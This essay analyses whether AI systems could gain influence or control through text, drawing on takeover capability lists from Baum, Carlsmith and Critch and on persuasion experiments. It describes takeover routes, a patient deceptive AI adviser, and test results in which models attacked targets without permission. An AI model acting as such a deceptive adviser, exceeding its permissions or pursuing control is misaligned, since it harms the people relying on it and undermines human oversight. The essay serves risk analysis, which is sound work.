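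That wording makes the claim narrow. It is about getting people to act in ways that are bad for them, so changing their opinions does not count. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people, particularly teams and especially those with simple automated tools, so an AI system that outperformed a random member of the public would not prove them wrong.

They stress self-interest because experiments tend to leave it out. They discuss a study of dangerous capabilities in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and had nothing to lose by saying so. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often do that willingly. In their view, neither result shows that an AI system could get someone to do something dangerous.

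A fair test would need a real loss with no compensating benefit. For example, an AI system and a team of experienced salespeople or negotiators could each try to persuade similar participants to keep £10 instead of £20. If the AI succeeded clearly more often, and kept doing so with larger sums and different kinds of harm, the prediction would be false. Researchers would have to agree in advance on what "meaningfully" means and whether the AI may talk for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they have not settled how to treat minor human limitations such as impatience. This matters because one of a machine's main advantages is that it can keep going for weeks.

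*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says that events are already proving the prediction wrong. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. It also mentions suicides linked to long conversations with chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged in a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The debates do not test the prediction, because they measured opinions. Newer trials do not clearly test it either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that AI systems out-persuaded expert humans on policy questions and charitable donations, but neither clearly goes against the listener's interests. The suicides and the plot against the Queen involved terrible harm to the people concerned, but it is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed, or whether a manipulative person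 would have had the same effect.

The reply makes a better argument about the supposed limit on performance. People were stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The limit was a human one, though it had looked like one set by nature. Persuasion might be similar, though people, unlike proteins, can become suspicious when someone studies them.

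Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, AI systems could still have a lot of influence. Fraudsters already persuade people to hand over their savings, and an AI system that was no better than a good fraudster would be consistent with the prediction while holding a million conversations at once. The prediction also doesn't cover actions that serve the listener's interests. An executive who follows an AI system's advice because it will make her rich is not acting against her own interest, even if she harms everyone else. The argument in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* requires only a modest edge over a few such people.

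### An adviser trusted for months

The campaign experiments measured the effect of a single contact from a stranger. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman making a pitch. The paper predicts that it will be "completely in your interest to trust what the AI says", and that the difficulty will be noticing the occasional piece of bad advice.

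According to the theory of cheap talk, advice carries information when the adviser and the client want the same thing, and on most questions an AI system and its user would. A system that helped someone with tax forms, medical questions and difficult emails for a year would deserve her trust on those subjects. If its aims differed from hers on one important decision, she would have no sign of it.

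A good record helps her less than it seems to. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser is only waiting for a decision that matters to it. After 1,000 pieces of good advice, she should still think the chance is 5%, because an honest adviser and a patient deceiver would both have given that advice. The record rules out only an adviser that is careless or always biased. If she is willing to act on 90% confidence in the adviser, she will follow its advice on the decision that matters to it.

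This is consistent with the prosecutor example. The client is rational, and she may do better over her lifetime by trusting the adviser than by refusing its help. But if millions of people rely on copies of the same system, the 5% chance that it is deceptive applies to all of them together, so either nearly all of them are safe or nearly all of them follow bad advice at the same time.

Sceptics can reply that people have always had trusted advisers, and that they check important decisions with someone else. The campaign research supports this reply, since Kalla and Broockman expected persuasion to fail once people had heard the other side. If an AI adviser steered a client towards a strange investment, her accountant or her brother could talk her out of it. That protection depends on the second opinion being independent, so it is much weaker if the accountant asks the same AI system, or if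 the client has stopped asking anyone else.

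## Which capacities control needs, and how many can be exercised through text

To take control, an AI system would have to do more than win people's trust, and several writers on AI takeover have listed what else it would have to do. These lists are a more direct test of the coverage claim than lists of human mental abilities, because the writers chose each entry for its connection with power.

### Three lists of capacities

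Baum works from seven characteristics. Six of them are capabilities that he takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

- Intelligence amplification: the system can increase its own abilities, for example by changing its code, running more copies of itself or getting more computing power.
- Strategizing: it can make plans for distant goals in a complicated world where intelligent opponents are trying to stop it.
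- Social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, whether or not they know they are helping.
- Hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws in computer systems.
- Technology research: it can lead the development of new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance.
- Economic productivity: it can earn money, or do so much of the economy's work that people are no longer necessary.

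The seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, is about what a system would do with these capabilities. Baum combines all seven in a simple formula:

R = P_T(C₁, …, C₆) × P_K(C₇)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it is able. If, for illustration, P_T were 10% and P_K were 30%, R would be their product, 3%. Baum gives no figures. The coverage claim concerns only P_T. Baum doesn't specify how the six capabilities combine to produce P_T, saying only that the relationship is complex because they assist one another. He also warns that they may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

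The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's list, as Baum summarises it, requires planning and strategic awareness, plus some combination of skills in science, engineering, business, military affairs, politics, hacking and persuasion. A system that was bad at hacking could therefore still qualify. Everything on Carlsmith's list fits into Baum's categories, but Carlsmith's list leaves out intelligence amplification.

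The main story in AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 online essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* starts from just two capacities, language processing and planning. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines them, and software companies use it to build a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. The assistant is so good that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other. By the time people realise that these companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

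Critch's list supports the coverage claim best of the three, because language and planning are enough to start the process. Finishing it takes more than that, and his automated companies also have robots, and factories that can build almost anything from raw materials, electricity and a few 3D printers. None of the three lists has a separate entry for physical work, although two of Baum's entries, technology research and economic productivity, depend on it.

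### Strategizing

A plan is a piece of writing, so a system can do nearly all of its strategizing through text if the facts it needs are in writing too. It may still lack facts that nobody has recorded, such as which of two rival generals the soldiers would follow.

Baum rated LLMs low as planners in 2024, partly because of a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum also pointed out that models that had written about wanting to avoid being shut down, which sounds like strategy, might only be repeating patterns from their training text.

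Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

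Baum's verdict on basic planning is therefore out of date, because an agent can't finish two days' worth of programming without breaking the work into steps and keeping track of them. But an agent with a 50% success rate on such tasks would complete ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, unless it could notice its failures and try again.

A long time horizon in software is also weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests of AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and architecture. The agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

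The larger gap in the evidence is about planning against intelligent opponents. Baum includes such opposition in his definition of strategizing, but programming tasks don't involve an opponent who adapts after a failed attempt. He mentions a 2022 system that played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray each other. The system planned against opponents, but it combined an LLM with separate planning software, and the game had fixed rules. A takeover plan would face people who could change the rules, for instance by disconnecting the system.

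### Social manipulation

Baum found evidence that LLMs showed promise in social manipulation. Some of it came from a text game in which one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer. More advanced models were better at playing the killer. He cautioned that a game is much simpler than real social life, and that fluent models could still miss the point, as ChatGPT did when it answered a question about managing the creation of a new universe with advice suitable for a small business.

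Later experiments strengthen the case for his rating of AI systems' persuasive ability, and in some of them AI systems were more persuasive than experts. But his category also includes trade and coercion. Anyone can type an offer or a threat, but backing it up takes money or some means of doing harm. A system could get either through its other capabilities, for example by earning money or stealing embarrassing documents.

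### Hacking

Hacking can be done through text more completely than any other capability, because an attacker works by reading code and sending commands. The main exceptions are machines with no network connection and systems that need a physical key.

In 2024, Baum found that LLMs were useful to human hackers but far from carrying out serious operations by themselves. The second finding no longer holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. According to *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities.

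Whether a system will hack without permission is a separate question from how well it can hack, and belongs under dangerous goals in Baum's formula. The evidence on this question conflicts. In the announcement, OpenAI describes testing whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would attack targets without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both models in a simulation, and The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

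The models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Different versions and safeguards may explain some of this, but neither percentage is a good guide to how often Astra would exceed its permission in a new situation.

### Intelligence amplification

Much of the work of improving an AI system also consists of writing text, including code, training examples and experiment designs. Baum described early cases of language models doing this work, such as a 2022 study in which they wrote a million programming problems with solutions and improved at programming by training on them. But such gains were limited to particular subjects, and the main advances still came from human researchers and large investments in computing power. He said he would be much more concerned if existing LLMs were doing most frontier research.

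AI companies now claim to be moving in that direction. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

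The evidence from outside these companies is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often agents fail at research, but they suggest that a company's share of machine-written code overstates how much of its research AI can do.

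Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, looks at a narrower skill, writing GPU kernels. These are the small programs that make graphics chips perform an AI model's calculations efficiently. He considers tests of this skill a meaningful signal of how good AI systems are becoming at building themselves. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can measure a kernel's speed.

AI research has come much closer to the point that would worry Baum but has not reached it, since people still lead most of the work even by Anthropic's own estimate. Text also can't supply the chips and electricity that a better training program needs. A system with money could rent computing power online, but its growth would depend on how much others were willing to rent to it.

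### Technology research

Mathematics can be done through text more completely than any other part of research. A proof consists entirely of text, and a computer can check it if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI's announcement of Astra included two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without them could contain errors.

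This is a big change from the research tools Baum assessed. He described Galactica, a scientific LLM that Meta withdrew after three days because it made up science. He also noted that the best scientific models were specialised, which would make them worse at the other tasks a takeover needs. Astra is a general model that can do mathematics, operate a computer and write emails.

New mathematics doesn't give anyone power over people, however. Baum had in mind technologies such as weapons and surveillance, most of which need experiments and manufacturing as well as ideas. A system can write the design for a drone, but someone has to build and test it. OpenAI says Astra can work directly in scientific software, inspecting data and helping researchers decide what to investigate next. This is still assistance to human research, though at a much higher level than in 2024.

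### Economic productivity

Baum expected LLMs to earn some income but doubted that they could automate the whole economy, because they made things up, planned badly and were limited to language. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests how much paid computer work AI agents can do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

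When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% in July 2026, for Claude Fable 5. By 10 November the record was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next best model scored 21.3%. Part of the rise by July came from better software around the models. Because agents overrated their own results, the testers added a separate "critic" agent that inspected the work and sent it back for changes.

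The failures in the July tests show a weakness in the argument that text is a universal interface, because an agent can send every command as text and still be unable to see that the result is wrong. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of basing the picture on its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. An automated judge made similar mistakes. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges accepted 6.25%. According to the Center for AI Safety, this happened because judging a project requires opening the files in professional software and examining them as a client would, which is among the things agents do worst.

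Welingelichte Kringen points out that the index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and jobs that last for months, so the 41% figure applies only to the index's projects and not to all remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly object that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole digital profession. Before the AI starts, someone else has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and collected the files.

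Despite these limits, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is strong evidence that AI agents can earn money from computer work. It is much weaker evidence for an economy that no longer needs people, the other half of Baum's category.

### The six together

Text gives a system access to some part of every capability on Baum's list:

| Capability | What text covers | What it leaves out | Baum's view in 2024 | Evidence since then |
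|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Nearly all planning | Unrecorded facts | Poor | Much longer software tasks, but little testing against opponents |
| Social manipulation | Argument, deception, offers and threats | The means to back them up | Substantial promise | Better results in persuasion experiments |
| Hacking | Nearly everything | Disconnected machines, physical keys | A tool for people | Agents have broken into a real company |
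| Intelligence amplification | Code, training examples, experiment design | Chips and electricity | Far short | AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but people lead most research |
| Technology research | Mathematics, design, analysis | Experiments and manufacturing | Far short | New mathematics, with people still doing the physical work |
| Economic productivity | Much computer work | Manual work | Some promise | Success on test projects up from 2.5% to 41.3% |

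This list strongly supports the coverage claim if the claim means that a system could exercise a large share of each capability through text. It supports the claim less strongly if the claim means that current LLMs are good at all of these capabilities, although LLMs are much closer to that than they were in 2024.

### Why a large share may not be enough

Suppose someone scored a system from 0 to 1 on each of the six capabilities and gave it 0.9 for five of them and 0.1 for the other. The average and the product are very different:

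average: (5 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 6 ≈ 0.77

product: 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

If a system scores 0.9 on five of the six capabilities and 0.1 on the sixth, its average score is the natural measure of how much of what it needs it has, which is more than three-quarters. Multiplying the scores is more appropriate if they are independent chances of success and a takeover needs all six to succeed. The system then has a 6% chance of taking over. Raising one of the strong scores from 0.9 to 1 would barely change this, but raising the weak one from 0.1 to 0.2 would double it. A system could therefore seem harmless for years because of a single weakness and become dangerous soon after overcoming it.

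Some capabilities can make up for others, so neither calculation describes the real situation very well. Baum gives the example of social manipulation helping with hacking, as when an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password. Suppose hacking is the weak capability, with a 0.1 chance of success, but the system also has a 0.5 chance of getting the password by deception. If the two attempts are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the product of all six rises from 0.06 to 0.32. The attempts might not be independent, since an alert security team would be more likely to stop both.

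Money is the most flexible substitute. A system that couldn't do some kinds of work could pay people to do them, and clients already do this on a small scale. In PYMNTS's September 2026 survey, *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish AI-produced work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Such hiring wouldn't seem unusual to the people involved.

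Planning is harder to replace, because a system needs some judgment to know which weaknesses matter and whom to pay. Carlsmith's list requires planning but leaves the mix of other skills open, and Baum finds it difficult to imagine a takeover without significant strategizing. A system could use an ambitious person's plan, but that person might then end up in control instead.

Critch's essay describes a way around even this requirement. In his story, the software plans only how to make each company more productive, and competition drives out the companies that keep people in charge, without anyone planning a takeover. He also describes versions in which companies automate engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves to keep up. The outcome is the same because the pressure to produce more cheaply doesn't depend on who acts first.

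The gradual route also removes much of the need for intelligence amplification and hacking, because developers improve the software to meet customer demand and companies willingly give it access to their systems. A system could therefore score low on several of Baum's capabilities and still gain a great deal of influence. This route's weakness is that it needs people to keep cooperating for years, while courts, voters and worried employees have many chances to slow it down.

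All these scores also depend on the opposition the system faces. A system that could break into most of today's networks might fail against defenders using equally capable AI to find and repair the same flaws. The two lists of capabilities that Baum draws on most include little about the strength of the defences a system would have to overcome.

### Who would do the physical work

Any lasting takeover would need physical work. Data centres depend on people to supply electricity, cooling and spare parts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving vehicles as a notable exception. Tests of humanoid robots in November 2026 found similar difficulties with housework.

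Most electricians don't ask why a customer wants a building rewired, so an AI system with money could hire them without persuading them of anything unusual. But secrecy gets harder as a project grows. If a project needs 1,000 workers and each has an independent 0.1% chance of becoming suspicious and warning someone who can stop it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Paying them also takes a lot of money, and freelance work may not bring in enough. The median project in the Remote Labor Index paid $200. If clients paid only for good work, an agent that succeeded 41.3% of the time would earn about $83 per attempt at that price. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. That was a limit, not the average cost, and some projects paid much more than $200, but an agent doing these jobs might still make little profit. A modern chip factory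 costs billions of dollars. Stealing funds or controlling a large company would bring in money faster, but victims and shareholders would be more likely to notice.

Software can do some physical work where it already runs the machines, as it does in power grids, warehouses and many factories. A system that hacked a power grid might be able to turn it off. Keeping the grid running for years is much harder, because repair crews have to fix lines brought down by storms and replace transformers that wear out. Hacking therefore gives a system more power to disrupt physical infrastructure than to maintain it.

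The remaining possibility is that people do the work because they accept the system's instructions or depend on its services. This would give the system control, and not just influence, if too few of them could refuse together and survive the consequences.

In one version of Critch's story, governments want to shut down the automated companies but can't without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them for survival. Those people protect the system even though nobody has persuaded them that it should be in charge. Robots would make the system more secure, because it could then keep operating even if its human supporters stopped supporting it.

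## What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Researchers have tested persuasion more directly than any other part of the influence claim. In a typical experiment, a participant rates a policy from 0 to 100, has a typed conversation with an AI system that argues for it, and then rates it again. Some people would change their rating anyway, so a comparison group has a conversation about something else. The effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. Researchers report it in percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on the 0-to-100 scale.

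### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people who had good reasons to try hard. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The researchers paired each participant at random with a person or a leading AI model and did not reveal which. The two took turns writing, typically for 14 minutes.

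The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The debaters researched their issues in advance and practised on real participants for about an hour and a half. The 19 canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

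In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people by an average of 13.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group. They were more persuasive than the laypeople, the tournament winners, the debaters (by 6.0 points) and, in the third experiment, the canvassers (by 5.9 points). No individual human persuader did better than the AI. The human persuaders also differed surprisingly little in how persuasive they were, so an exceptionally persuasive person would be hard to find among people like these.

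In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

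Giving away part of a £1 windfall costs people money, so it is better evidence of influence than a rating on a scale. But it is not the self-harming behaviour that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about.

The conditions favoured the AI in some ways. Debaters and canvassers usually speak to people, but here they had to type. They couldn't paste in prepared text, and they had to wait for their partner's reply before they started writing. They were also talking to strangers. A friend, a family doctor or an experienced negotiator might do much better. The results therefore don't show that AI is generally more persuasive than people. However, an AI system pursuing influence could use text, where it has the advantage.

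### Why the AI won

The debaters wrote short messages and spent a minute and a half on each. The AI wrote more than five times as much and replied almost at once. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length of the AI's messages and delayed them to match the debaters' pace. They also gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

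| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Distance behind the unrestricted AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, so the unrestricted AI's advantage probably came from the volume of text it could produce. The researchers think the important factor is the number of checkable factual claims, such as "this scheme would cost £2 billion". The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much.

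Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, AI persuaders had no clear advantage over human ones. The researchers also checked whether the AI was more persuasive because it sounded more certain, but it used fewer words of emphasis than people did.

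This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because restricting the AI also gave participants more time to think of objections between messages. The 89% figure applies to group averages, so counting claims would be a poor way to predict whether a particular person will change their mind.

It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people might assume that a case with many claims must be strong. The last possibility is the most worrying, because adding claims would then help a bad case as much as a good one.

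Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This poses a problem for Mercier's account of open vigilance, since few people know enough about a policy to check 37 claims about it during a chat. Most are closer to the naive judge, who accepts the prosecutor's evidence without asking how he selected it.

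### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In earlier experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 LLMs to find out what makes AI persuasive. The experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, covered 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computation gained about 1.6 percentage points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

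They also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the second model picked one. *Artificial Influence* had predicted that this kind of selection would help. It added 2.3 pp for models that anyone can download but only about 0.6 pp for commercial ones, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. With this selection, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so someone who wanted a persuasive AI would not need a large company's cooperation.

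Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 percentage points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. This is evidence against the theory that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data. But the models had only the person's initial rating, a short explanation of it, and at most nine facts such as age and party, so the experiment didn't test what a system could do with a year of someone's private conversations.

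Instructions made a bigger difference. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values.

Telling the models to use facts also led them to make more false claims. About 81% of all claims in the experiments were accurate by the researchers' measure. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions and 62% when it was told to use facts. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more convincing. The errors look more like a side effect of making so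 many claims.

The researchers estimated that all the methods combined had an effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the policy. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

They also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring made AI messages on controversial American issues clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Interaction may help only if the model uses the extra turns to provide more information.

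### Elections and conspiracy theories

Most people have no strong opinion about most policies, so large effects on policy ratings may be weak evidence of AI's influence on more settled choices. David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could influence one of the most settled, the choice of a candidate in a national election.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an American experiment in which 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Polskie Radio reported that likely Trump voters still moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts were about four times as large as those from video advertisements in earlier elections.

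Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of up to 10 points among supporters of the opposing side. Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced a shift of more than 10 points. Human campaigns also had more success with ballot measures than in general elections.

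As in the policy experiments, facts worked better than other material, and discussing a candidate's policies worked better than discussing personality. The researchers had instructed the models to stick to facts, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Two campaigns using the same model could therefore mislead voters to different degrees without either intending to.

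Conspiracy beliefs are also hard to change, because many believers have already heard and rejected the official account. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI system reduced such beliefs, and they still found an effect two months later. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that LLMs could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. This suggests that AI persuasion doesn't depend only on patiently presenting good evidence.

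### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants to answer the same questions again. Of those in the three policy experiments, 2,782 did so, a median of 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

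Most of the loss seems to happen early. After one month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments, and about a third of the effect remained in the voter experiments. About 14% remained in the ten-month measurement, whereas less than 0.01% would remain if an effect kept shrinking to 39% of its size every month. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts a long time.

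The follow-up also answers a common objection to such experiments, that participants just say what they think the researchers want to hear. People would be unlikely to keep that up for ten months. Its weaknesses are that the team had not registered it in advance and that many participants did not return, although people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person.

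About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving, but the charity had already received the first donations. The fading of an effect protects people when an AI system needs them to keep believing something, as it would in Critch's story of automated companies, but much less when it needs only an immediate signature or payment.

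These figures also come from studies in which each person had one conversation, or a few on different subjects. Nobody knows whether talking to the same system every week would sustain the effect, strengthen it, or lead people to ignore the system.

### Labels and warnings

Many governments want companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and a European Union rule requiring this for chatbots took effect in August 2026. The evidence so far suggests that these labels don't make AI less persuasive, although we would expect them to if people distrust machines.

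*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted participants' views of the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect.

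Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. They recruited 1,500 British adults and used 60 policy questions on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade. Every participant talked to the same chatbot, but they saw different information about it:

- People who saw no label moved by 12.6 points.
- People who saw a prominent notice that the content came from AI moved by 13.1 points.
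- People who saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions moved by 6.3 points. The instructions revealed which side it would take, how it would argue and that it was supposed to hide its aim.

The simple notice failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The instructions disclosed the chatbot's goal, which is what a listener needs to know according to the theory of cheap talk. Participants who received the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

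People who had read that the chatbot would covertly try to persuade them still changed their views half as much as people who hadn't. A fully rational listener might do the same if the arguments were good. It is also unclear which part of the disclosure reduced the effect, and people might stop noticing such warnings once they see them every day.

A warning like this depends on someone knowing the system's aim and reporting it honestly. A political campaign knows what it has told its chatbot to do, but a developer might not know if its model had picked up a bias or an aim of its own during training. A warning that left this out would be wrong, even if the developer wrote it in good faith.

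Suspecting an AI of political bias can also make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, the suspicion helped people keep mistaken beliefs.

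People object to AI campaigning in principle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. When the campaign used a chatbot instead of a person, people found the contact less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it, both by about half a point on seven-point scales. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaigns.

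However, they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. Their disapproval might discourage organisations that care about their reputation, but would do less to stop one that hid its identity or an AI system acting for itself.

### From one conversation to a population

A chatbot that strongly persuades the participants in an experiment can still have little effect on a country, because most people will never talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. It concluded that the chatbots of the time probably posed no substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was difficult to get large numbers of people to talk to them.

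Suppose 5% of a population has one conversation like those in the experiments and responds in the same way as the participants. The average shift across the whole population is then:

immediately: 0.05 × 12.9 pp ≈ 0.6 pp

about ten months later: 0.05 × 1.9 pp ≈ 0.1 pp

These figures assume that nobody argues the other side. Even then, reaching 5% of people in a country with 50 million adults would take 2.5 million conversations, or about 580,000 hours at 14 minutes each. A human campaign would need more than 300 full-time staff for a year. Software could hold these conversations in a day, but 2.5 million people would still have to give it their attention. Participants in the experiments received about £12 an hour, and paying people at that rate would cost £7 million.

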